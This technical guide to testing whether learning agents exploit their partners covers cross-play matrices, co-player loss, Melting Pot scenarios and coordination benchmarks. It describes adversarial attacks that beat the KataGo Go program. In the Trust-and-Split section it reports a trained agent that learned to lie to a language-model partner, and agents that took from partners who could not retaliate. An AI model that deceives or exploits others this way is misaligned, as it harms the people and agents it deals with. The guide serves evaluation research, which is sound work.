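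Since harming a partner here lowers the agent's own score just as much, a lower score with strangers suggests private conventions, like those of runs A and B, rather than hostility. Forkel and colleagues showed that a training setting unrelated to competition can easily produce such a drop. They trained agents on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, and varied the entropy coefficient, which sets how strongly training encourages an agent to keep its choices random. With a coefficient of 0.01, agents scored 24.51 with their training partners and 15.45 with strangers. With 0.05, they scored 24.48 and 24.45. If a tester trained the competitive agent with the first coefficient and its cooperative twin with the second, the competitive agent could show a large co-player loss that had nothing to do with competition.

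The drop does not reveal what the convention was. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, look for conventions directly in the same card game. They calculate the exact probability that a card will fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view, and compare it with how often such cards fail. Cards failed 1.57 percentage points less often than predicted for agents trained to read hints literally, and 21.68 percentage points less often for agents at the fifth level of a training method that gradually allows more interpretation. The fifth-level agents lost little when one convention was blocked, partly because they conveyed the same meaning in other situations. They lost 1.84 points when several were blocked at once, compared with 0.77 for the separate blocks added together. A tester who blocks one suspected convention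 and sees no change has therefore not ruled it out.

Some drops in cross-play scores come from handshakes, which are early moves that let an agent recognise its training partner and treat anyone else differently. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) counters them by switching between familiar and unfamiliar partners within training episodes, so that a failed handshake no longer reliably identifies a stranger. A tester can adapt this by letting the training partner play the opening and then replacing it with a stranger. If the agent then cooperates well, it had probably been treating strangers differently on purpose. If the two still misunderstand each other, clashing conventions are the likelier cause.

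### Mixed-motive games: two numbers in every cell

The payoffs are (5, 5) if the negotiator splits evenly and (8, 2) if it overclaims. Both add up to 10, so a matrix of summed returns would not show the partner's loss. Each cell must therefore record both players' payoffs.

The table also needs rows for the comparison agents, paired with the same opponents. Suppose that several negotiators each trained against a different trusting opponent, and that an honest comparison agent leaves each opponent with five tokens. If the negotiators learned to overclaim only against their own training opponents, the co-player loss is three tokens on the diagonal and zero elsewhere. If they learned to take from anyone who allows it, the loss is three tokens in every cell, so there is no gap between the diagonal and the rest. A small gap is a good result in coordination research, but in a test for exploitation,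 a small gap combined with a high co-player loss is the most worrying result.

The diagonal can also overstate how cooperative agents are. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, agents learned to extort a fixed partner that adapted within each episode, then became cooperative when paired with each other. A matrix containing only these extorters could miss how they treat the fixed partner, so that partner needs a column too.

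A low score for both players suggests a clash over what is fair. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, use a game in which two people want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the game Bach or Stravinsky, one training run may settle on Bach, which gives the highest total, and another on Stravinsky, which gives the worse-off player more. When agents from the two runs meet, both get nothing. In the experiments, separately trained agents still cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but they did much worse in bargaining games if they had learned different standards of fairness. In a more complex game, an agent that punishes defection mistook some of its partner's fair moves for defection and punished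 the partner for them. A tester who saw only the punishment could mistake it for unprovoked harm.

Stastny and colleagues also found that an agent willing to follow either standard ends up following the one its partner insists on. Suppose the row player insists on Bach and its partner gives in. The row player then gets 2 more than it would by choosing Stravinsky, and its partner gets 1 less. This meets the definition of exploitation, but the agent may be maximising the total payoff. The tester can find out by swapping the roles. As the column player, an agent that maximises the total will still choose Bach, even though it gets 1 instead of 2, while a selfish agent will hold out for Stravinsky.

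### Confidence intervals, clusters and weak agents

The 90 off-diagonal cells in a ten-by-ten cross-play matrix come from a sample of only ten training runs. Forkel and colleagues point out that the usual average over these cells is unbiased, but its usual standard error is biased because cells that share an agent are not independent.

Suppose each run adds a fixed amount to the score of any pair it joins, so that M(i, j) = a_i + a_j. The average of all 90 cells is then twice the average of the ten contributions, and so is the average of any five pairs that use each run once. The other pairings therefore add no information about the average, but the usual formula treats all 90 cells as independent and gives a standard error about four times too small. In real games, the extra pairings can add some information because particular agents may play unusually well or badly together.

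The remedy that Forkel and colleagues propose for two-player games is to train 2m runs and use each in only one pair. The tester averages the two ways of assigning the roles within each pair, which gives m independent scores, and then calculates:

standard error = (standard deviation of the m scores)/√m

95% interval = mean ± t × standard error

Here t comes from Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, and it is 2.78 for five pairs. If the five scores are 9, 12, 14, 15 and 20, their mean is 14, the standard error is 1.82, and the interval runs from about 8.9 to 19.1. The interval is wide because it is based on only ten runs. For co-player loss, each independent observation needs one competitive run, one comparison run and one partner run, none of which is used in any other observation.

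This takes a lot of computing time. Forkel and colleagues used the ordinary formula for their main Hanabi results, partly because a single run took more than 40 hours. The error bars on those results may therefore be too narrow. A tester who can do only a few runs can keep the full matrix and estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole runs. Fukushima and Puphal similarly resample whole games instead of single plays, because the plays in a game share a deck and a history.

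The average cross-play score can be misleading even when its interval is correct. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, observed that cross-play scores tend to fall into several clusters, as they do in the three-by-three example. A small number of seeds may miss a cluster. Weak agents can also distort the average. In one version of the training code that Wolski and colleagues tested, three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker policies. Eight seeds form 28 pairs, and 18 of those include at least one of the three. Using each seed in only one pair does not reduce this share on average, but it does prevent repeated use of the same seeds from making the interval too narrow. The report should therefore show the whole matrix and identify the weak runs.

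Removing weak agents is reasonable in a study of coordination, but it can spoil a study of exploitation, because a filter based on general skill might remove the agents that have learned a narrow trick, such as AlphaStar's main exploiters. The tester should fix the exclusion rule before looking at the cross-play scores, and publish the results with and without the excluded agents.

### Are different seeds different enough?

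Agents that differ only by seed may be very similar. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, trained ten Hanabi agents with each of three algorithms and scored all 900 pairings. They also measured how often the new partner in each pairing would choose the same action as the agent's training partner in the same situation. The cross-play score rose almost linearly with this agreement, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.91. A tester can calculate the same figure from game records and report it beside each score. If an agent exploits strangers that agree with its training opponent on 95% of moves, that is only weak evidence of how it would treat less familiar partners.

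Separate teams would also write the training code differently, and Wolski and colleagues tested whether that matters. They used Other-Play, a method that discourages arbitrary conventions, in a cooperative game called Yokai. They produced 22 implementations by varying the network type, learning-rate schedule, starting weights and other details. They trained eight seeds of each, or 176 policies in total, then discarded 11 implementations whose self-play scores fell below 5.

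| Pairing | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds, same implementation | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Different implementations | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

The averages are nearly equal, which supports the common practice of varying only the seed, but the intervals are wide enough that the true difference could be a few tenths of a point. The experiment also covered only one game, one underlying learning algorithm and one coordination method, and that method is designed to remove the conventions on which implementations might disagree. The experiment gives no reason to think that varying only the seed is enough in a competitive league.

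### Flaws that every agent shares

Cross-play reveals differences between runs. If the recipe itself produces a flaw, every run may have it and the matrix may look perfectly regular.

Separately trained Go programs can share a weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs (2022)* describes an attacker that trained only against the program KataGo and beat it by exploiting its poor judgement of circular groups of stones. Without further training, the same attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two separately built programs that even the best human players almost never beat. Tseng and colleagues then built a Go program around a different type of neural network, and circular attacks beat it too. They think self-play training is a likely remaining cause. Cross-play among these programs would be unlikely to expose the weakness, because ordinary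 strong play doesn't set up the attack.

Cross-play can also miss a habit of exploiting others if all the agents share it. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations (2026)* paired simulated drivers from five seeds in all 25 combinations and found that they performed about as well with drivers from other seeds as with copies of themselves. This is good evidence that the drivers didn't rely on private conventions. But if all five had learned to pull out in front of cautious drivers, and none of the five drove cautiously, the results could look the same.

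The matrix therefore needs columns for partners that weren't trained with the same recipe. The model from before competitive training and the cooperative twin are useful because the tester already has them, and held-out populations add partners with different training histories. At least some of these partners should be unable to retaliate, because the threat of retaliation can keep an agent from exploiting a partner when it otherwise would.

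## Unfamiliar opponents and opponents trained for the test

Agents trained with the same recipe may share its blind spots and habits. To find out how an agent treats anyone else, the tester needs held-out co-players, which are reserved for testing and which the agent never met in training. Some should be so simple that the tester knows exactly what they will do. At least one should be trained specifically to beat the tested agent. The results of that test are easy to misread because they measure the agent's weaknesses, not its treatment of others.

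### Choosing the co-players

| Co-player | How to get one | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator that never retaliates | A script, or training on both players' summed reward | Whether the agent takes when taking is safe |
| Defector | A script, or training on its own reward alone | Whether the agent defends itself |
| Reciprocator | A script such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move | Whether the agent shares when taking would cost it |
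| Agent from another training method | Another laboratory, or imitation of human play | Whether the agent's success relies on a flaw that one method produces |
| Human | Volunteers, or a model trained to predict human moves | Whether the behaviour affects people |
| Opponent trained against the tested agent | Reinforcement learning with the tested agent frozen | How badly the tested agent can lose |

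In a game without language, a scripted co-player can be written in a few lines of code. Piche and colleagues wrote two for Split No-Comm, a game related to Trust-and-Split but without communication, in which two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points to a player, and both players see all the values. The cooperative script claims all ten of an item that is worth more to it than to its partner, none of an item that is worth more to its partner, and five when the values are equal. The defecting script claims ten of everything.

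A co-player that has to talk is harder to script. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) made cooperators and defectors by giving the language model GPT-6-Luna a role in its instructions. The defector is told that the others' earnings don't matter, but it isn't forbidden to help them. Prompted partners may not behave as labeled. When Piche and colleagues prompted an untrained model to play tit-for-tat, it did roughly that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but failed to cooperate reliably in the two bargaining games. The tester should therefore check how each partner actually plays before using that partner to judge other agents.

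The game also needs checking, because an agent's restraint is weak evidence if taking from others wouldn't have raised its return. *OpenSocialJax* checks this with a Schelling diagram, which plots the average returns of a cooperator, C(x), and a defector, D(x), when x of their co-players cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma that Piche and colleagues used, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. So C(0) = 0 and C(1) = 3, while D(0) = 1 and D(1) = 5. Defecting earns more whatever the partner does, yet two cooperators do better than two defectors. For its five-player games, *OpenSocialJax* ran every number of cooperators from zero to five. In its harvesting game, defecting earned more at every point on the diagram.

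The wording of the instructions can by itself make language models cooperate. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) has models play a six-player game in which the group faces a shared risk. Each model plays with copies of itself, with a scripted partner, and in groups that include a second model. Some reruns remove two phrases that hint at an equal split, and others use neutral wording, such as "a shared account". An agent that stops sharing when such a hint is removed was probably following the hint.

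Human partners are slow and expensive to recruit, so a model that imitates them can sometimes replace them in early tests. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page of specially trained Go networks includes one trained on a large number of human games to predict the moves of players at every rank. Such a model is also useful because it was trained by a different method from most strong Go programs, which learned by self-play.

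### The Melting Pot protocol

Melting Pot, a set of test games from Leibo and colleagues, provides a standard way to mix tested agents with held-out ones. The procedure starts with a substrate, which is the map, objects and rules. In Clean Up, for example, players earn reward for picking berries but not for cleaning the river, and the berries grow poorly if nobody cleans it. The 2021 version had 21 substrates for two to sixteen players.

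The tested agents train on the substrate for as long as their developers like, but only with one another. The testers build a background population of bots. They reward each bot for particular events, such as cleaning or eating, and join the resulting behaviours with simple code. In Clean Up, for example, one bot cleans only if other players are cleaning. The testers then run each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes with other bots and reject any that doesn't do what they intended.

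A substrate together with a background population makes a scenario, in which no tested agent may train. There are three ways of filling the seats, shown here for a game with eight players:

| Mode | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | Six tested agents, two background players | Whether the tested agents still do well with a few strangers among them |
| Visitor | One tested agent, seven background players | Whether a newcomer can fit in with an established group |
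| Universalization | Eight copies of one tested policy | What happens if everyone behaves this way |

Melting Pot's main score leaves out the background players, so a tester looking for harm to others also needs their average return. The difference between this average with the tested agent and with a comparison agent is the co-player loss for the group. In visitor mode, the group average can hide a large loss to one player. If the newcomer takes 7 points from one of seven background players, the average falls by only 1. The tester should therefore also report the loss for each partner separately. Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring how equally the background players' returns are spread, which would detect some of these uneven losses.

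Melting Pot left resident mode out of its own analysis of the background population because resident mode has too few background players to give a good sample. The extra episodes are worth running in a test of exploitation, since a lone outsider among many copies of the tested agent is in the weakest position. Universalization can't replace resident mode, because agents that treat their own copies well and take from everyone else would pass it.

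Leibo and colleagues trained two versions of each of three learning algorithms, one rewarded for individual return and one that shared reward across the group. In Bach or Stravinsky and in Stag Hunt, players do best by cooperating but risk getting little if a partner backs out. Two of the group-reward algorithms did about as well in training on these games as their individual-reward versions, but they scored closer to random play with the unfamiliar background population. This was partly because they had learned only how to cooperate, so defectors could take advantage of them. Sharing reward can also produce lazy agents, which leave others to earn the reward.

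But the background players generally earned more with the group-reward agents than with the selfish ones. The exceptions were games such as Collaborative Cooking, where the group-reward agents hadn't learned the task properly and so made poor partners. The selfish agents usually had the higher main score, though not in Clean Up, where only group-reward agents learned to do significantly better than random. Anyone who compared only main scores would therefore usually have picked the agents that left the background players with less.

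Melting Pot has since grown to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. Its later use in contests has shown how a high score can mislead. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed a contest in which 23 teams entered agents for 51 held-out scenarios. The top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that didn't call for cooperation, and some lower-scoring agents had stronger cooperative abilities. The winner had written a fixed policy by hand for particular substrates. Holding back the partners did not prevent this, because entrants knew the substrates in advance.

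*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar contest for language-model agents, with situations such as haggling over fruit or deciding whether to strike. Several teams reported that their agents had done markedly better on the practice scenarios than on the 14 held-out ones. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. The contest is limited as a test of exploitation because the organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains for both sides, and a skilled selfish agent would cooperate in those too. Scenarios in which an agent can take from a partner without losing anything itself are more revealing.

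### What the Trust-and-Split results show

The experiments by Piche and colleagues include such partners, along with defectors and reciprocators, which makes them a good case to work through. In Trust-and-Split, if the two claims add up to more than ten coins, each player gets a share in proportion to its claim. These are the average returns per round for the pairings of the greedy agents, the cooperators and the reciprocators:

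| Pairing | First agent's return | Second agent's return | Explanations of the first agent's play that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | All four |
| Greedy, cooperator | 50.6 | 17.5 | Best-response skill or a disposition to take |
| Greedy, reciprocator | 30.0 | 26.2 | A disposition to take |
| Cooperator, cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 | None needed |
| Reciprocator, cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 | Reciprocity in most seeds, with some taking |
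| Reciprocator, reciprocator | 41.6 | 41.6 | Reciprocity or best-response skill |

When two greedy agents play each other, each claims all ten coins and gets five. A coin is worth 10 points with the winning hand and 1 without it, or 5.5 on average, so each agent averages 27.5 points. The tester learns almost nothing from this pairing, because claiming everything is the best reply within the round to a partner that claims ten. A player that claims c coins gets 10c/(10 + c) of them, which rises with c. An agent would therefore claim everything whether it was skilled at finding the best reply, was retaliating, took everything out of habit, or used a trick that happened to suit this partner.

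The cooperators had done nothing to provoke the greedy agents, so reciprocity doesn't explain the greedy claims. A strategy that works only against particular opponents doesn't explain them well either, because the greedy agents had trained only against copies of themselves and still took more than half of the coins from the unfamiliar cooperators.

Part of the cooperators' loss may have been a misunderstanding. A cooperator that claimed all ten coins whenever it held the winning hand would get five of them against a greedy partner. Those five coins are worth 50 points, and each player holds the winning hand in about half of the rounds, so the cooperator would average 25 points a round. The cooperators averaged only 17.5, so they apparently claimed too little even when the coins were worth more to them. Greedy claims alone would account for about 25 of the 32.4 points they lost. The other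 7.5 must have some other cause, such as a stranger's messages leading them to hold back. Game records would show whether the messages had this effect.

Playing against reciprocators distinguishes best-response skill from a disposition to take. Two reciprocators earn 41.6 each by sharing, so a greedy agent that could read its partner would have started to share at some point in the ten rounds. The greedy agents kept taking even though sharing would have earned them more, and both sides ended up close to the 27.5 that comes from claiming everything. We would expect this if the agents had a disposition to take, though it could be just a habit of claiming ten coins. These results don't show whether the disposition exists outside Trust-and-Split.

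It is harder to say why the reciprocators took from cooperators. The two seeds that turned out greedy account for some of it. Split No-Comm helps with the rest, because its cooperator is a script and there are no messages to misunderstand. By the rules of that game, two cooperative scripts earn 127.5 points each per round. Taking the script as the comparison agent gives:

| Agent paired with the cooperative script | Its own return | Script's return | Co-player loss | Gain |
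|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defecting script | 141.7 | 68.3 | 59.2 | 14.2 |
| Reciprocators, all eight seeds | 134.0 | 102.7 | 24.8 | 6.5 |
| Reciprocators, without the two greedy seeds (estimate) | 131 | 114 | 13 | 4 |

The last row assumes that the two greedy seeds played like the defecting script. Even without those seeds, the reciprocators gained about 4 points from a partner that had never wronged them and lowered its score by about 13. Purely reciprocal agents would have done neither. Most likely, the reciprocators had also learned, to a small extent, that some partners don't retaliate. Yet in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained in the same way cooperated with a partner that always cooperated, although defecting would have earned them 5 points a round instead of 3. The same training method therefore produced slightly different dispositions in different games, so a report on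 reciprocators should specify the game.

Piche and colleagues trained a smaller agent against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, and the agent learned to claim that scissors beat rock. This shows that ordinary reward-seeking can find a weakness in GPT-OSS-120B, which was running with low reasoning effort and reasoned about arithmetic instead of whether its partner might be lying. A fresh agent trained against GPT-5 nano found the same lie, but took about 150 training steps instead of 50. The GPT-5 nano result comes from a single run.

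New agents trained with the same algorithm against frozen reciprocators moved towards cooperation, on average across eight seeds. Whether the algorithm produced a liar or a cooperator therefore depended on the opponent it trained against. This doesn't show how the finished liar would treat a new partner. A tester could check by freezing both liars, swapping their targets, and then pairing each with a cooperator and a reciprocator. If the liars start sharing with the reciprocator, they have learned more than a fixed habit of lying.

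### Exploitability and the approximate best response

Training an opponent against a frozen agent is the usual way to estimate the agent's exploitability. In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of a policy π is

exploitability(π) = U(BR(π), π) − v

where U(BR(π), π) is the return of a best-responding opponent and v is what that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors v is 0, so the player who chooses rock 60% of the time has an exploitability of 0.4.

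Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, far too many for anyone to calculate a best response. The tester instead trains an approximate best response, an opponent that learns to score as highly as possible against the frozen agent. The opponent's score gives a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is, so a failed attack may only mean that the opponent needed more training.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) compares two approaches. ISMCTS-BR combines reinforcement learning with compute-intensive search to learn a best response to the agent. MADRID looks directly for game situations that the agent handles badly, without training an opponent. MADRID is much faster, but the situations it finds matter less if no opponent can bring them about.

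Neither exploitability nor an approximate best response measures how much the tested agent takes from others. In Trust-and-Split, no partner can average more than 27.5 points against an agent that always claims ten coins. A partner that fooled a cooperator in every round would get all the coins and average 55. The greedy agent is therefore less exploitable than the cooperator, even though it is the one that harms its partners. Piche and colleagues also note that a worst-case guarantee is hard to define outside zero-sum games, where an opponent's best result need not be the agent's worst.

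A trained co-player can still help with the question of harm if the tester changes what it learns to do. The tester can freeze the tested agent and train a partner to maximise its own return when playing with it. If the partner does well by cooperating, as happened with the reciprocators, earlier partners may have lost because they didn't know how to deal with the agent. If even this partner does badly, misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the earlier losses.

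The tester could also search for the partner that the agent harms most, by training a partner and rewarding it for a high co-player loss. To earn that reward, the partner must do well with the comparison agent and badly with the tested one. A partner rewarded only for earning little would learn to lose points on purpose with any agent. Finding a partner with a high co-player loss would prove that a harmful matchup exists, but not that such partners are common.

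### An attacker that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

The clearest known exploit that depends on the matchup comes from Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how an attacker learned to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program at the time. The attacker began with random weights and played against frozen versions of KataGo, moving to stronger versions as it improved. It learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

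KataGo chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, measured in visits, and more visits make it stronger. With 4,096 visits per move it is far stronger than any human, but the attacker beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. The attacker beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture.

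The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. This circle of results identifies the attacker's strategy as an exploit, because a program that had simply become better at Go would beat the amateurs too. Any test of a strategy suspected of working only against a particular opponent should therefore include a much weaker opponent. Testing only against held-out champions would have missed the attacker's losses to amateurs, the most informative result.

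An earlier attacker, which used an even narrower trick, won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the experimenters added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 of its games.

The ring attack is harder to classify because it sometimes worked on other programs. The attacker's low win rate against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo understates how well the attack transfers, because its search was still predicting KataGo's replies and the new opponents often played differently. A Go expert on the research team studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack by hand. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server and also beat Leela Zero. Other people have since used the attack against more programs,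 including FineArt and Sai.

An exploit can therefore be useless against most opponents and still work on many that the attacker has never played. It works only on opponents with a particular weakness, which a whole family of programs may share. A tester whose held-out set contained only such programs might mistake the ring attack for a general skill, while one who tested only against amateurs would see no exploit. It is more accurate to report that the attack works on Go programs that misjudge rings of stones.

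In a game where harm depends on skill, low transfer may also mean that the agent tried to exploit new opponents and failed. The attacker tried to win every game but couldn't beat most of the new opponents it faced. The tester should therefore look for attempts as well as results, for instance by counting how often the agent sets up its usual trick.

### Defending the Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way, so that it would learn to resist the attack. The original attacker's win rate then fell almost to zero. But when researchers trained the attacker further against the retrained network, it started winning again with a slightly different ring.

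Tseng and colleagues tested this defence on later networks, along with the nine rounds of attack and defence and the new type of neural network described earlier. They attacked each defended program with an attacker trained for the purpose. The table includes the first retrained attacker as well:

| Defended program | Type of attack | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
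| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 42% | 65,536 |
| Program with a vision transformer | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

In the gift attack, which was new, the attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, expecting to take one back. The rule against repeating a position then forbids the recapture. The program had trained against rings, but it had an unrelated weakness that nobody had looked for.

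The defences did make attacks harder. A second attacker, trained from an early starting point against the program that had been through nine rounds, won 81% of games when the program used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against an attack that stays the same also takes relatively little computing. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. *Beyond the Board*, the research team's own summary, reports that the program learned to resist all the earlier attackers but not new ones.

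The newest network in those experiments dates from May 2024. KataGo has released stronger ones since, most recently in March 2026, and its developers continued training to fix particular blind spots through 2025. The published ratings don't show whether a newly trained attacker could still beat these networks, because they come only from games between KataGo networks, which would also have missed the original weakness. The project warns that someone seems to have tuned one small network on its list of extras to beat superhuman opponents, and that this network may play badly when behind or in unfamiliar situations.

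Developers who train an agent to stop exploiting people could run into the same problem. If they penalise it for taking from a fixed set of partners, it may learn to spare only those partners, much as KataGo learned to resist the particular rings it had practised against. Those partners can no longer serve as held-out co-players, so a test of the retrained agent needs new ones, including some that can be exploited in different ways from the old ones.

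## Coordination benchmarks: can the agent work with a stranger?

A partner may lose points because the agent took them, or because the agent is hard to work with. To find out which, the tester needs to know how well the agent cooperates when it has no reason not to. Zero-shot coordination benchmarks measure this by pairing the agent with a partner it has never practiced with. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) reserves the term "zero-shot coordination" for games in which the players' interests fully align.

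### Ten levers

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the difficulty with a small game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same one, they receive its payoff; otherwise, they get nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9.

Two agents that train together will settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1 every time. But nothing distinguishes those nine, so agents from another training run will probably settle on a different one. When agents from separate runs play together, they pick the same lever about one time in nine and average 0.11. They would earn 0.9 every time if both pulled the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out.

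Other-Play is a training method that leads agents to this choice. It looks for the policy

π* = argmax over π of the average, over all φ, of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where J is the expected shared return, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ can be any reshuffling of the nine equal levers. In practice, each player sees its own random relabelling in every training episode. "Lever four" then no longer means the same lever to both players, and only the 0.9 lever is still reliable.

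Other-Play needs the designer to supply the relabellings, and relabelling doesn't remove every arbitrary choice. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two routes to the same total, where one route gives a point immediately and the other gives it a step later. Other-Play never swaps the routes because they differ in more than their labels, so separately trained agents can still pick different ones.

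### A turn of Hanabi

In Hanabi, a team tries to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each card in place earns a point, so the maximum is 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's hand except their own. On each turn, a player can use a token to tell a partner which of their cards have a certain colour or number, discard a card to recover a token, or play a card. If the played card doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives.

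Suppose your partner holds a red 1, which the team needs, and you point out that the card is red. A partner who assumes that hints mark playable cards will play it, but another may have learned that "red" means "discard your oldest card". Hu and colleagues saw this kind of confusion between agents from different training runs, when one agent named a colour to mean "discard your first card" and the other took it to mean "play your second".

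They trained 12 agents with each of four methods, and the relabellings were swaps of the five colours. In the card-prediction task in the table, the agent learns to predict whether a card is playable.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

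As in Forkel and colleagues' experiments, none of these agents had played a competitive game, so competition did not contribute to the drop with strangers.

Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an ordinary self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. Yet the self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so its cross-play score was a poor guide to how it would do with people.

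### Overcooked and Yokai

Hanabi no longer separates the best methods. Agents trained with Forkel and colleagues' high-randomness method score almost the same with strangers as with their training partners, so a competitively trained agent that does well at Hanabi may still struggle in a harder game.

Overcooked tests whether two agents can coordinate their movements. They play cooks who share a small kitchen on a grid, and at each step each cook moves, waits or uses whatever is in front of it. The cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, fetch a plate and deliver the meal, and both receive the same reward. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, they can carry ingredients around a central counter in either direction or pass them across it. If the two cooks learned to go around in opposite directions, they will keep blocking each other.

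*The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) adapts the card game Yokai to make agents keep track of what a partner knows. The small version has nine face-down cards in three colours, and the players must group them by colour. On each turn, a player looks at two cards privately, moves one card, and then either turns over a hint card or places one that is already face up. A hint can show several colours and doesn't have to be true. Players can no longer move or look at a card once it has a hint on it.

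Instead of taking a turn, a player may end the game. If the cards are correctly grouped, the team scores

5 × hints still face down + 2 × hints turned over but not placed + correct hints − wrong hints

The two-player game has four hint cards, so a team that uses all of them correctly gets only 4 points, while a team that stops sooner can earn up to 20. A player who stops too soon scores zero or slightly below zero. To decide when to stop, a player therefore has to infer from the partner's moves what the unseen cards are.

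| Method, two players | Score with training partner | Score with strangers | Wins after stopping early, with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 | 50% |
| High-randomness training | 7.5 | 4.1 | 69% |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 83% |

With their training partners, all three methods won more than 90% of the games they stopped early, so much of the loss came from misreading an unfamiliar partner. Five people averaged 5.7 over 25 games without the agents' memory aid. High-randomness training beats Other-Play in Hanabi but loses to it here, so a tester should use more than one game.

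A small gap between the two scores can also mislead. In the three-player version, high-randomness agents scored 0.9 with both training partners and strangers because they had learned to end the game on the first move.

### Why familiar-looking partners inflate scores

Many methods train an agent with a population of self-play partners. If the test partners also come from self-play, they will be much like those the agent practised with, and a high score is weak evidence of how it will do with anyone else. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) ranked five training methods in Overcooked by how well their agents did with people and with other kinds of partner. In the Counter Circuit layout, COLE came first with self-play partners and fourth with people, and the reverse was true of HSP. The correlation between the self-play and human rankings was only 0.10.

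ZSC-Eval is their toolkit for making better test partners. The tester lists events that can happen in the game, such as picking up an onion. The program then draws random weights for a few of them and trains a partner on the reward

r_w = r + w · φ

where r is the game's ordinary reward, φ records which events occurred and w holds the weights. One partner may like handling plates, for example, and another may avoid the pot. A teammate trains alongside each partner on the ordinary reward alone and becomes an approximate best response to it.

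The program next picks a varied subset of these partners. Two cooks with different habits may need exactly the same help, so it compares their best responses rather than the cooks. It counts the events in each best response's play, records the counts as a list θ, and fills a table with the dot products K_ij = θ_i · θ_j. It then searches for the subset whose table has the largest determinant, a number that is large when the lists differ and zero when two are identical. For example, two best responses with event counts (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a determinant of 1, while two that both have (1, 0) give 0. The program also adds earlier, less skilled versions of the chosen partners to the set.

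Some partners are easier to score with than others, so ZSC-Eval divides the agent's return by the return of that partner's best response. An agent that earns 100 with a partner whose best response earns 200 gets 0.5, while an agent that earns 36 with a partner whose best response earns 40 gets 0.9. The overall result is the average of the middle half of these ratios.

This method ranked the five training methods exactly as people did in Counter Circuit, and almost the same way in a second kitchen, where the correlation was 0.90. Two kitchens and five methods are not much evidence, and the partners can only be as varied as the tester's list of events. Wang and colleagues also found that two popular kitchens, Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, hardly separated the methods. Even plain self-play did well in them, so a good score there is weak evidence that an agent can work with a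 stranger.

### People and their stand-ins

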